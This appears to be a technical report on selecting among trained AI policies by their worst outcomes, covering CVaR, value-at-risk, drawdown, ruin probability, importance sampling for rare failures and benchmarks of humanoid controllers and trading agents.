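# Choosing among trained policies by their worst outcomes instead of their average

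## The choice after training and the criteria for making it

Policy selection is the step between training a machine-learning system and putting it to use. A policy is a trained rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does, such as a controller that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands or a language model running under a particular prompt. Developers usually end up with several policies, because the same algorithm gives different results from different random seeds (the numbers that start off its random draws), and because they save checkpoints during training and try several settings, prompts or whole models. These policies form a candidate set, a finite list from which developers can usually deploy only one.

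Developers choose among trained policies by testing them. A rollout is one complete test run of a policy, and its return is the total reward in that run, where higher is better. Returns vary between rollouts because the situations a policy meets are partly random, and its own actions may be too. Each candidate therefore has a distribution of returns, which the developer has to reduce to something that can be ranked. The usual rule is to use the mean. Other rules, most of them from insurance and finance, use the bad outcomes instead.

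### Why the mean is the default

Developers choose policies by their mean return partly because reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains policies by reward, normally searches for the policy with the highest expected return. *Safe RL*, a set of lecture slides by Petrik (2023), gives this as the field's standard objective, and it would be odd to train for one quantity and select for another without a reason. The mean also takes relatively few rollouts to estimate, since every rollout contributes to it. Over many independent runs, the total return settles near the number of runs times the mean. A developer who makes thousands of runs, and can cover each failure with the surplus from the successes, will therefore very probably get the highest total return from the policy with the highest mean.

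That argument holds only when there are many runs and the operator can absorb failures. In Petrik's example, which meets neither condition, a farmer uses a policy to decide how much pesticide to spray. One rollout takes a year, no reliable simulator exists, and a failed crop can be catastrophic. The slides plot three policies that each earn an expected $1,000 a season but have very different spreads, so ranking them by the mean produces a tie.

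Real trained policies can also have an acceptable average and far worse outcomes in the tail. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested simulated robots that incur a cost whenever they break a safety rule, with a budget of 25 per episode and 100 test episodes for each trained policy. On one navigation task, a method averaged a cost of 20, within the budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 204. On a walking task, the same method produced five policies from training runs that differed only in their seed. Four of them stayed within the budget on average over their worst tenth of episodes, while the fifth exceeded it, at 28.3.

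### Five ways to score the bad outcomes

Write R for the return of one rollout. The simplest criterion is the worst case, the lowest return that can happen at all:

worst case = the largest r for which P(R < r) = 0

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald built a general theory of decisions around the worst case. His minimax rule chooses the option whose maximum loss is smallest. Petrik calls the worst case "simple but inflexible and overly conservative". It gives an outcome with a one-in-a-billion chance as much weight as an outcome with a one-in-ten chance. In robust reinforcement learning, "worst case" means the lowest expected return across plausible models of the environment, which averages out bad luck within a single run. In this report, "worst case" means the lowest possible return, and "worst observed run" means the lowest return among the rollouts actually made.

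The economist A. D. Roy introduced probability into the criteria with his safety-first rule of 1952. Under this rule, an investor fixes a disastrous level d and chooses the portfolio with the smallest chance of ending below it, P(R < d). Roy worked from means and covariances and used an upper bound on that chance as his measure (Holton, 2002, *History of Value-at-Risk*).

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the same idea read the other way. The user fixes a probability, the tail level α, and reads off the return that goes with it:

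VaR_α(R) = the smallest r for which P(R ≤ r) ≥ α

At α = 0.05, value at risk (VaR) is the return at the edge of the worst 5 percent of rollouts. Holton finds a rudimentary version in a 1980 US Securities and Exchange Commission rule that required securities firms to hold enough capital to cover, with 95 percent confidence, the losses of a 30-day liquidation. J.P. Morgan published its in-house method in October 1994, and according to MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001), that method became the industry's benchmark. VaR's defect is that it doesn't measure how bad returns get beyond the edge. For example, Petrik plots two distributions with different tails and the same VaR of −8.2.

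Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) repairs this by averaging over everything inside the tail:

CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) × the integral of VaR_u(R) over u from 0 to α

In words, it is the average return within the worst α fraction of rollouts. The quantity already had several names, mean shortfall and tail VaR among them, when Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed how to compute it without finding the VaR first. Rewritten for returns, their formula is

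CVaR_α(R) = the maximum over z of { z − E[max(z − R, 0)] / α }

where E stands for the expected value. Take a threshold z, work out by how much runs fall short of it on average, divide that shortfall by α, and subtract the result from z. The z that makes the answer largest is the VaR (or one of several equally good values), and the answer is the CVaR. To estimate it from test data, replace the expected value by the average over the rollouts.

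Many people instead average all the returns at or below the VaR. This shortcut is correct for smooth distributions, but it fails when a single return has positive probability, as Petrik warns and the example below shows. Rockafellar and Uryasev ruled out this case by assumption in 1999 and covered it in a later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*.

Sign conventions differ across this literature, which causes confusion. Machine-learning papers often use returns, so the bad tail is the lower one and a higher CVaR is better. Rockafellar and Uryasev use losses, so the bad tail is the upper one and a lower CVaR is better. They also label CVaR by the confidence level β = 1 − α, where α is the size of the tail, and β is typically 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99. Tetteh and Fleming use costs, which behave like losses, but they label the tail by its size, so their CVaR at 0.1 is the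 average cost of the worst 10 percent of episodes. Setting loss = −return and flipping the sign of the resulting CVaR converts between losses and returns. From here on, this report uses returns, the lower tail and α, except where a study measures losses or costs.

None of these criteria registers how a run got to its final total. For that, let W_t be the running total at time t: the balance of an account, or the reward so far. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from an earlier peak:

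maximum drawdown = the maximum over all times s ≤ t of (W_s − W_t)

Drawdown comes from trading and fund management, where a client may invest on the day of the peak and suffer the whole fall. Larger values are worse. A longer run leaves more time for a fall, so only runs of equal length can be compared fairly. Drawdown varies from run to run, as return does, so a developer still has to summarize it by its mean or its tail. Uryasev, in *Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR)*, presents a "conditional drawdown-at-risk" alongside the ordinary CVaR.

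The oldest of the five is the probability of ruin, the chance of reaching a state from which there is no recovery. Starting from a reserve W_0 = u and running to time T,

probability of ruin = P(W_t < 0 for some t ≤ T)

Ruin probability comes from insurance. The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg introduced the basic model in 1903 and Harald Cramér generalized it in the 1930s, according to *Ruin probability for the quota share model with phase-type distributed claims* (2023). In the model, premiums come in at a steady rate, claims of random size arrive at random times, and ruin is the first moment the surplus drops below zero. For an insurer that starts with an empty reserve and faces no time limit, *Rate of Convergence of the Probability of Ruin in the Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2019) gives the probability of ruin as 1/(1 + θ), where θ is the margin of premiums over expected claims. At a margin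 of 10 percent, the insurer makes money on average but goes broke with probability 0.91. Outside insurance, the surplus need not be money, and a robot that breaks beyond repair has reached ruin in the same sense.

### Two policies under every criterion

Suppose policy A returns 10 with probability 0.99 and −500 with probability 0.01, and policy B always returns 4. A's mean is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9, so A wins on the mean. For the CVaR at 5 percent, fill the worst 5 percent of A's outcomes from the bottom. The failures take up 1 percentage point, and ordinary returns of 10 fill the other 4:

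(0.01 × (−500) + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = −92

B's CVaR is 4, and B wins by a wide margin.

Drawdown and ruin are defined over a sequence of runs, so suppose the operator makes 100 runs in a row and adds up the returns. A fails at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63, and each failure reduces the running total by 500, which takes 50 successful runs to earn back. If the operator starts with a reserve of 200, a failure in any of the first 30 runs causes ruin, and the probability of such a failure is 0.26. A later failure can also reduce the reserve enough for the next one to cause ruin, which raises the total probability of ruin to about 0.33.

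| Criterion | A, true value | B, true value | Better policy | A, from 50 rollouts without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 4.9 | 4 | A | 10 |
| VaR at 5 percent | 10 | 4 | A | 10 |
| CVaR at 5 percent | −92 | 4 | B | 10 |
| Worst case | −500 | 4 | B | 10 |
| Chance of a drawdown of 500 or more in 100 runs | 0.63 | 0 | B | 0 |
| Probability of ruin in 100 runs, reserve of 200 | 0.33 | 0 | B | 0 |

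VaR also ranks A first, and by a wider margin than the mean does. VaR is the return at the edge of the worst 5 percent, and A's failures all lie beyond that edge, so A's VaR would still be 10 if a failure returned minus five million. The shortcut for CVaR, averaging all returns at or below the VaR, has the same problem. A never returns more than its VaR of 10, so the shortcut averages all of A's returns and gives the plain mean, 4.9. A developer who used it would deploy A, believing they had chosen by CVaR.

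B would also win in this example at a tail level of 1, 10 or 50 percent, because A's CVaR equals 10 − 5.1/α for any α of at least 0.01 and stays below 4 until α reaches 0.85. The difference between their best returns, 4 for B and 10 for A, matters more than the choice of 5 percent. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a policy falls short of its best possible return less often than the tail level, its CVaR moves exactly with its mean. So if two candidates share the same best return and both fall short of it on fewer than 5 percent of runs, the mean and the 5 percent CVaR must rank them alike, however bad the failures are.

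An operator with deep reserves and a long horizon has good reason to choose A. Over 100 runs, A ends ahead of B about 74 percent of the time, because even with one failure it totals 490 against B's 400. Over 10,000 runs, A ends ahead about 96 percent of the time. But an operator with a reserve of only 200 has a one-in-three chance of exhausting it within the first 100 runs.

### When the test never reaches the tail

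The comparison so far assumes that the developer knows A's probabilities. In practice the developer has only a sample of rollouts. In a test of 50 rollouts, A has a 0.99^50, or about 60 percent, chance of producing only clean ones, and every criterion then selects A. The last column of the table shows the results of such a test. A's sample mean, sample VaR, sample CVaR and worst observed run are all 10. Drawdown and ruin are zero for both A and B, so A's higher return breaks the tie.

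The other four times, A fails at least once. A single failure among 50 rollouts lowers A's sample mean to −0.2, below B's 4, so B wins on the mean as well. With 50 rollouts, both criteria favour A after a clean test and B after any other, so switching from the mean to CVaR never changes the choice between these two policies. The criteria can disagree only when the test is longer than 85 rollouts, the length at which one failure makes A's sample mean equal to B's.

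The estimates can be much too high or much too low. A's true CVaR is −92, but the sample CVaR from 50 rollouts is 10 with no failures, −194 with one and −398 with two, so no test of that size can return a value close to −92. At a tail level of 5 percent, the estimate averages only the worst two and a half rollouts. Even the 100 episodes used by Tetteh and Fleming leave only ten to average in a 10 percent tail, so the standard error is large.

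At 95 percent confidence, 50 rollouts without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 5.8 percent. If A failed at that rate, its mean would be about −20, so the clean test does not even establish that A is better on average. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing one of A's failures, the developer needs about 300 rollouts, or about 30,000 if the failure rate is one in ten thousand. Petrik's farmer, who gets one rollout a year, would need about 300 years to complete even the smaller test.

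This is usual with plain Monte Carlo evaluation, which runs the policy on randomly drawn situations and uses the resulting frequencies and averages. Bourigault and colleagues describe the same problem in language-model agents. Runs seldom reach the states that lead to the worst outcomes, such as a step at which a tool returned a wrong value, so complete rollouts spend almost the whole evaluation budget (the number of rollouts or queries the developer can use before having to choose) on other states. Evaluators can avoid some of that waste if they can start a run from any chosen state, but in many settings they can't.

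Choosing between A and B raises three questions: which criterion to use, how to estimate it, and how much average return the operator gives up by following it. The first depends on which outcomes the operator can survive, and test data can't settle that. A million rollouts would estimate A's mean of 4.9 very precisely, and a developer ranking by the mean would deploy A with more confidence than before. The second is a statistical problem, and choosing the right criterion doesn't help solve it if the sample contains no failures. As for the third, choosing B gives up 0.9 per run, or 18 percent of A's average return.

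## Fifty humanoid controllers ranked by probability of failure

A developer needs about 300 rollouts to be reasonably sure of seeing a failure that happens once in 100 runs, and a well-trained policy can fail a thousand times less often. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, looked for a way to measure and compare such policies with a manageable number of rollouts. They used a simulated humanoid that has to keep its balance and a simulated car. Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, an overlapping team, found in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* that agents with human-level average scores could still fail catastrophically in simple mazes.

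The criterion in the DeepMind work is a simple form of the probability of ruin that considers only whether a rollout ends in a catastrophic failure. Each rollout begins from a starting condition x, such as a pose or a stretch of road, which the simulator draws at random from a distribution p(x). The policy and the simulator may also behave randomly, so the same start can lead to failure in one rollout and not in another. If f(x) is the chance of failure from start x, the policy's failure probability r is the average of f(x) over starts drawn from p.

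### The 1/ε rule

Showing by random testing that r is below some small number ε takes at least about 1/ε rollouts. A policy that fails at exactly the rate ε gets through n rollouts without a failure with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is close to e^(−nε). At n = 1/ε that is 37 percent, so more than a third of such policies would still pass the test. For 95 percent confidence, the developer needs about 3/ε rollouts without a failure. Estimating r with a standard error of 10 percent of r takes even more, about 100/r rollouts.

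Uesato and colleagues illustrate the rule with a self-driving car company that decides one at-fault crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. A car that causes more than one crash per 100 million miles does more harm than good, and the company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles to find out whether its car is below that rate.

### Pricing the crash into the reward

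One could object that if the company knows how bad a crash is compared with a mile of driving, it can write that into the reward, with +1 for each mile and −100 million for a crash. The mean reward would then account for crashes, and the company wouldn't need a separate criterion for bad outcomes.

Ranking cars by mean return is right in principle. If r is the chance of a crash per mile, the mean return per mile is 1 − 100,000,000 × r, which weighs crashes against miles exactly as the company does. But the penalty for a crash does not affect the result of a test in which no crash happens. Suppose one car crashes once in a billion miles and another crashes five times as often. Their true means are 0.9 and 0.5. Over ten million test miles, the first has a 99 percent chance of not crashing and the second has a 95 percent chance. If neither crashes, both sample means are exactly 1.

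Assigning a penalty to failure also makes the mean very slow to estimate. For a car at the break-even failure rate, the return on a single mile has a standard deviation of about 10,000, so even ten billion test miles would leave a standard error of 0.1 on a mean that is at most 1.

A developer who accepts the objection therefore still has to estimate r. To calculate the mean, the developer can measure the ordinary return with ordinary rollouts, estimate r with a method built for rare events, and multiply r by the penalty for a failure. The estimate of r needs to be fairly precise. If it is one in 100 million and may be wrong by a factor of three either way, the mean per mile could be anywhere from +0.67 to −2.

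### Sampling the dangerous starts more often

Random testing spends most of its rollouts on starts from which the policy almost never fails. Importance sampling, an established technique for estimating rare events, draws the starts from another distribution q(x) that favours dangerous ones, and then corrects for the change by weighting each failure:

estimate of r = (1/n) × the sum over all n rollouts of C × p(x)/q(x)

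where C is 1 if the rollout failed and 0 if it didn't. If q makes a start 20 times as likely as it would be in use, a failure from that start counts as one-twentieth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals r on average over repeated tests, for any q that gives some probability to every start from which the policy can fail.

The choice of q determines how much the estimate varies from test to test. It might seem best to sample in proportion to p(x)f(x), so that a start twice as likely to fail comes up twice as often. That turns out to be too aggressive. The variance depends on the sum of p(x)²f(x)/q(x) over all starts. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one start to another can't reduce this sum, so p(x)²f(x)/q(x)² must be the same everywhere. Taking the square root gives the best density:

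q(x) proportional to p(x) × √f(x)

An invented example shows how much the square root matters. Suppose one start in 1,000 is hazardous and leads to failure 10 percent of the time, while each of the rest leads to failure one time in a million.

| How the starts are drawn | Share of rollouts from hazardous starts | Rollouts per failure seen | Rollouts needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, from p | 0.1% | 9,900 | 59 |
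| In proportion to p × f | 99% | 10 | 59 |
| In proportion to p × √f | 24% | 42 | 1 |

Sampling in proportion to f produces a thousand times more failures than random testing but does not make the estimate more precise. Almost every failure comes from a hazardous start and has a tiny weight. Occasionally an ordinary start leads to a failure with a weight of 101, which distorts the estimate. Sampling in proportion to the square root of f leaves enough rollouts on the ordinary starts to keep their weights near 1.

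### A predictor learned from weaker agents

The best density requires f, which the developer doesn't know. Learning f from the finished policy would take many failures, which the developer doesn't have. Uesato and colleagues instead used data from the training run, which includes many starts and their outcomes, because the humanoid falls often early in training. They trained a failure predictor on this record of weaker agents and used its output in place of f when choosing starts for the final one. Scoring a start takes far less computation than a rollout, so an evaluator can score a great many starts and run only a selected few.

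The estimate is unbiased even if the predictor is inaccurate. A predictor trained on weak agents will exaggerate how often the final policy fails, but multiplying all its predictions by the same factor doesn't change q, and the weights correct for the remaining errors on average. A poor predictor does make the estimate less precise, and the loss of precision can be large if the predictor rates a dangerous kind of start as safe.

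After a training run of 300,000 episodes, the final humanoid policy failed once per 110,000 rollouts under random testing. At that rate, a random test a third as long as training has a 40 percent chance of finding no failure, and one as long as training still has a 7 percent chance. Estimating the failure probability to within a factor of three took 510,000 random rollouts, but only 15,000 with the predictor, which is 34 times fewer. The random-testing figure is about what we would expect from simply counting failures, because 510,000 rollouts contain between four and five failures on average, and the count falls within a factor of three of that average about 94 percent of the time.

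### Thirty-six ties among fifty checkpoints

Uesato and colleagues then used both kinds of test to choose among 50 checkpoints of the humanoid policy. Under random testing, 36 of them never failed, so they tied for first place with an estimated failure probability of zero. The checkpoint chosen with the predictor was more than three times as robust as the one chosen by random testing.

Checkpoints with no observed failures can still have quite different failure rates. A policy that fails once per 110,000 rollouts has a 91 percent chance of getting through 10,000 random ones without a failure, and a policy that fails three times as often has a 76 percent chance, so a test of that length does little to distinguish them. Testing 50 policies like the first long enough to expect one failure from each would take 5.5 million rollouts, 18 times the number of training episodes. The predictor makes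 the comparison feasible by using 15,000 rollouts per policy, but the total of 750,000 is still two and a half times the number of training episodes.

Mean return would have broken the tie, but mostly by how well each checkpoint did in runs without a failure. The failures would hardly have affected conditional value-at-risk at 5 percent either, unless the penalty for failing were enormous, since one in 110,000 rollouts is only one in 5,500 of the worst 5 percent. A developer who cares about failures this rare has to rank checkpoints directly by their probability of failure.

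### Do later agents fail like earlier ones?

The saving depends on the final policy failing from starts similar to those where earlier policies failed. This must have been true to a fair degree for the humanoid, or the predictor would have brought no saving. But when Uesato and colleagues replayed starts that had led to failures during training, they found no failures for one humanoid agent, so whatever carried over to that agent was more general than a list of bad starts.

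Recent work on robots suggests that the assumption may not hold everywhere. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) follows policies through successive rounds of improvement. In one task, canning meat, the robot has to grasp a jar, open the lid and then fetch a sausage. The original policy reached the sausage stage in 24 percent of episodes. After two rounds, the robot reached it in 79 percent, and fetching the sausage became the next bottleneck. A predictor trained on the original policy would have learned much more about failures with the jar and lid than about failures with the sausage. The humanoid's task has no such sequence of stages, which may be part of why its failures stayed similar. Predictors trained on early checkpoints seem most likely to be out of date on long tasks.

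*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) ran one agent with two different robot policies on the same 510 test episodes. The agent failed 164 episodes with both policies, close to the 168 expected if failures were independent within each task. One policy's failures therefore helped predict which tasks the other would fail, but not which scenes within a task. The two policies were built separately and failed often, so the result bears only indirectly on successive checkpoints that rarely fail. It does suggest that how well a predictor transfers between policies depends on how much detail it uses.

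Candidates from different training runs are a harder case than checkpoints of one run. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023) tested whether simulated agents could take over from states that other agents had reached. Humanoid agents failed 38 percent of the time even when the same algorithm had trained both agents, which balanced in different postures. A developer choosing among random seeds would probably need a separate predictor for each, built from that seed's own history. The failure probability r also depends on the distribution of starts as well as the policy. A humanoid that almost never falls from its usual starts may fall often from unfamiliar ones, and importance sampling estimates r under p, whether or not p matches what the policy will meet in use.

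When the assumption fails, the test results may not show it. If the earlier example had a second kind of hazardous start, as common and as dangerous as the first, but the predictor treated it as ordinary, the true failure probability would double to about 2 in 10,000. A test of 1,000 rollouts would produce around 24 failures of the known kind and, 93 times out of 100, none of the unknown kind. The estimate would then be about 1 in 10,000, with an apparent error of about 20 percent. In the remaining cases, one heavily weighted failure would push the estimate to about seven times the true value. The average over many tests would be correct, but a developer runs only one. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves more generally that when the sampling distribution misses an important failure region, the estimate is systematically too low and its measured error can look small.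 A follow-up, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), offers a guarantee against such underestimation, but requires an assumption about the shape of the set of failures.

This error matters more than its size suggests when choosing among candidates, because the developer picks the policy with the lowest estimated failure probability, and that estimate may be too low because the predictor missed some of the policy's failures. Testing the chosen policy again at random is a partial safeguard, but the 1/ε rule applies to that test too.

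### Rare-failure estimation in 2025 and 2026

Later methods keep the weights but change where the sampling distribution comes from. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) makes the distribution depend on the system's current state, so that the test can push towards failure throughout a long run, not only at the start. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) addresses the problem of the single test with an estimator whose error bounds hold for a finite number of samples.

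He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, do not rely on predecessors. They train a risk model on the current policy's rollouts and, in their locomotion and manipulation experiments, collect new rollouts after every update. This keeps the model up to date as the policy's failures change, but training it requires failures of the current policy, and at a failure rate of 3.6 in 10,000, random search finds about one per 2,800 rollouts. They aim to collect training data for the policy, and they treat the model's score as a ranking of risk, not a probability.

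They also mix in some uniformly drawn scenarios so that every scenario remains possible. If a fixed share of the starts comes from p, no weight can exceed one divided by that share. With a share of 10 percent, the variance is at most about ten times that of random testing, however bad the predictor is. But the mixture can't make up for a region the predictor misses, because it finds that region only a tenth as fast as purely random testing would.

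Evaluators of language models also use this mathematics. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. Failures clustered heavily. On one problem, 82 percent of gpt-oss-20b's errors came from variants containing the fraction 2/7. Their method learns such clusters from the model's errors and samples them more often, which in the best case cut the number of queries 156-fold. Most gains were far smaller, and there was hardly any gain where errors were common or spread out. Each problem had a limited number of variants, so they could run them all and confirm that their confidence intervals were right, which a humanoid developer can't do.

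Much of the randomness in a language model comes from its own choice of words, so a fixed prompt can lead to failure on one run in a million. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample from less safe versions of the model and reweight the results. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeated querying but requires access to the model's weights. They also found that the ranking of two models can depend on how many answers are sampled per query. A Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer queries than a Qwen model until they had sampled about 1,000 answers per query, and to more queries after that.

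Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a copy of the model to produce the rare event and then sample from that copy. As in the 2018 work, a weaker version of the model supplies the failures, but here the evaluator creates that version deliberately. Their test events were mostly harmless, such as the appearance of a particular word, which let them compute the true probabilities independently, down to one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method reduced computation more than 800-fold on average compared with plain Monte Carlo, even counting the training of the copy. For an event with a probability of 2.6 in 1,000, it took about 59 times more computation than plain Monte Carlo, so it saves computation only when failures are rare. Yang and colleagues state that well-behaved importance weights cannot prove that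 the copy covers failure paths nobody has seen.

These methods can separate candidates that look equal on ordinary benchmarks. On one of the mathematics problems, Kim and colleagues estimated failure rates of 0.025 percent for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.061 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so all three would count as more than 99.9 percent accurate. But some models never failed on some problems, even in a million draws. In those cases the researchers could report only a range from zero to 5.3 failures per million, so two models with that result on the same problem remain tied.

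## Learning curves and trading accounts judged by maximum drawdown

Maximum drawdown, the largest fall from an earlier peak, depends on the whole course of a run, whereas the failure probability used for the humanoids depends only on whether the run fails. Maximum drawdown can therefore distinguish between policies whose final results are identical.

Suppose two trading accounts start at 100 and end at 160. One goes 100, 120, 140, 160 and never falls. The other goes 100, 150, 90, 160, falling 40 percent from its peak. Analysts usually express an account's drawdown this way, as a percentage of the peak. The mean, CVaR and worst case of final returns are the same for both accounts.

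Maximum drawdown depends on the order of gains and losses as well as their size. An account that starts at 100, gains 10 percent on two days and loses 10 percent on two others ends at 98.01 in any order. If gains and losses alternate, starting with a gain, the maximum drawdown is the fall from 110 to 98.01, or 10.9 percent. If both gains come first, the account climbs to 121 before it falls, and the maximum drawdown is 19 percent. Both cases have the same four daily returns, so the mean, volatility and CVaR of those returns are the same. Drawdown gets worse when losses cluster, as they do when a policy keeps making the same mistake while conditions stay bad.

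### Longer records have deeper falls

Even a policy with no skill and no bias will show a large drawdown if it runs for long enough. The standard model is Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time. Magdon-Ismail, Atiya and colleagues (2004), in *On the Maximum Drawdown of a Brownian Motion*, worked out how its expected maximum drawdown grows with time. With no drift, meaning no tendency to rise or fall, the result is

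expected maximum drawdown = √(π/2) × σ × √T ≈ 1.25 × σ × √T

where σ is the daily volatility and T is the number of days. The square root comes from the random walk itself. At any given moment, the drop from the highest point so far has the same distribution as the distance from the starting point, which follows from the symmetry arguments in Almost Sure's *The Brownian Drawdown Process* (2023), and that distance grows with the square root of time.

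A daily volatility of 1 percent therefore gives an expected maximum drawdown of about 20 percent over 250 trading days and about 40 percent over 1,000. Those figures assume a fixed stake, with daily gains and losses added rather than compounded. If the account compounds, they are about 18 and 32 percent. Either way, a policy tested for four years looks much riskier than an identical policy tested for one year.

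Expected maximum drawdown eventually grows in proportion to time if a policy loses money on average, but only logarithmically if it makes money. Under the long-run formula quoted in *Limiting Distribution of Maximum Drawdown for Brownian Motion*, a policy that gains 0.1 percent a day with 1 percent daily volatility adds about 7 percentage points of expected maximum drawdown each time its record quadruples in length.

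A developer can try to correct for differences in record length. Magdon-Ismail and Atiya (2004), in *Maximum Drawdown*, proposed scaling laws for comparing the return-to-drawdown ratios of funds with track records of different lengths. These corrections assume that the records follow a random walk, and they become less reliable as the records depart from one.

### One record is one observation

A year of trading contains about 250 daily returns but only one maximum drawdown. In the driftless example, where the expected maximum drawdown is 20 percent, nine records out of ten would have a drawdown between about 10 and 35 percent. If two policies have daily volatilities of 1 percent and 1.25 percent and their accounts move independently, comparing their drawdowns over a single year identifies the safer policy only about two times in three. Comparing the volatilities of their daily returns would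 identify it almost every time, because it uses all 250 days. But volatility doesn't measure the clustering of losses, and that clustering is the main reason to look at drawdown.

Real markets vary even more. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) reports the maximum drawdown of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, over three periods of 217 to 253 trading days. It was 8.9 percent in the 2026 period, 24.5 percent in 2022 and 33.7 percent in 2020. Yet SPY gained 17.2 percent over the 2020 period, more than the 12.1 percent it gained over the 2026 period.

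Splitting or shuffling a single record gives more drawdowns to measure, but both methods have limits. Splitting a four-year record into single years gives four drawdowns, none of which can include a fall that lasts longer than a year. Shuffling the daily returns gives thousands of artificial records but breaks up the clusters in the original. Neither method can produce a daily loss that never happened during the test.

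### Drawdown along a learning curve

Reinforcement-learning researchers borrowed drawdown from finance to describe unstable training. An algorithm's score may climb for a million steps and then collapse. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed a set of metrics for this and other kinds of unreliability. Some measure spread, using the range of the middle half of the results. The others measure risk, and all of these are CVaRs taken over different data:

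- the changes in score from one evaluation to the next during training
- the drawdown at each evaluation during training
- the final performance of separate training runs of the same algorithm
- the returns of repeated rollouts of one fixed, trained policy

The drawdown metric measures the drop from the best score so far at every evaluation point, then averages the worst α fraction of these drops. Unlike maximum drawdown, it rates a run that collapses and stays down for a long time as worse than one that dips equally far and recovers at once. It is the only one of the paper's metrics biased by how often the developer evaluates the algorithm, so the paper advises comparing it only between experiments with the same evaluation frequency and length of training.

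Chan and colleagues applied the metrics to two groups of algorithms. They ran five algorithms for continuous control (REINFORCE, DDPG, PPO, TD3 and SAC) on simulated robot tasks such as Ant and Humanoid, with 30 training runs per task. They evaluated each run every 1,000 steps for two million steps, then tested the last checkpoint in 30 rollouts. They also analysed existing training data for four variants of the game-playing algorithm DQN on 60 Atari games, with five runs per game.

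Ranking the algorithms by reliability gave different results from ranking them by median performance. On the robot tasks, SAC and TD3 had the best medians during training and were about equal, but SAC did better on every reliability metric computed during training, including drawdown. After training, both still had the best median performance but did relatively poorly on the reliability metrics for fixed policies. On Atari, Rainbow had a significantly better median than IQN, but IQN scored better on many of the reliability metrics.

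Chan and colleagues divide each algorithm's CVaR across rollouts by its median performance. Their apparent finding that, for fixed policies, the best algorithms have the worst tails depends on this scaling. Suppose one policy has a median return of 5,000 and a CVaR of 3,000, and another has a median of 1,000 and a CVaR of 900. The second ranks as more reliable, at 0.9 against 0.6, but the first earns more than three times as much in its worst rollouts. A developer choosing what to deploy would normally want the unscaled CVaR.

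The drawdown of the learning curve also matters less after deployment, because users of a fixed checkpoint never experience the falls that happened during training. Those falls matter directly if the policy keeps learning while in use. Otherwise, they mainly indicate that the last checkpoint may be far worse than the best one, so the developer needs to save and test checkpoints often. The CVaR across training runs has a similar limit, since it describes what an algorithm tends to produce and not the particular policies in a candidate set. With five runs, as on Atari, the CVaR at any tail level up to 20 percent is the result of the worst run.

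*Neetyabhas* (Venugopalan, Deshkar and colleagues, 2026) extends the metrics to compare algorithms that choose lockdowns and vaccination measures in a simulated epidemic.

### Trading agents ranked by return and by drawdown

In a trading account, drawdown measures money that the operator has actually lost. Benchmarks for language models that trade shares often report it next to the return, so readers can see when the two rank models differently. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave each of 13 models a simulated $100,000 to trade 20 large US stocks over 82 trading days, from March to June 2025. It ran each model three times and averaged the results. The passive baseline bought equal amounts of all 20 stocks at the start and held them.

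| Model | Return | Maximum drawdown | Rank by return | Rank by drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Think | 2.5% | 14.9% | 1 | 13 |
| Qwen3-235B-Ins | 2.4% | 11.2% | 2 | 1 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 2.2% | 14.2% | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 6 (tied) | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.3% | 13.1% | 9 | 3 |
| Passive baseline | 0.4% | 15.2% | – | – |

The model with the highest return had the deepest drawdown of the 13. Switching to the other version of the same model would have reduced the drawdown by 3.7 points and the return by only 0.1 points. The returns of both versions had a standard deviation of more than half a point between runs, so the difference in return could easily be chance. The three runs also covered the same 82 days, so they show how results vary with the models' randomness but not how they vary across market periods.

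Chen and colleagues rank the models by a score that averages return, drawdown and the Sortino ratio (return divided by downside volatility), after putting all three on a common scale. Kimi-K2 ranks first on this score, although it leads on neither return nor drawdown. GPT-OSS-120B ranked last by return in a falling market and first in a rising one.

### Low drawdown from holding cash

Every model in StockBench had a smaller drawdown than the passive baseline, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the agents can manage downside risk. An account can get the same result simply by holding less stock. An account kept entirely in cash has no drawdown, and keeping half the money in cash roughly halves the drawdown.

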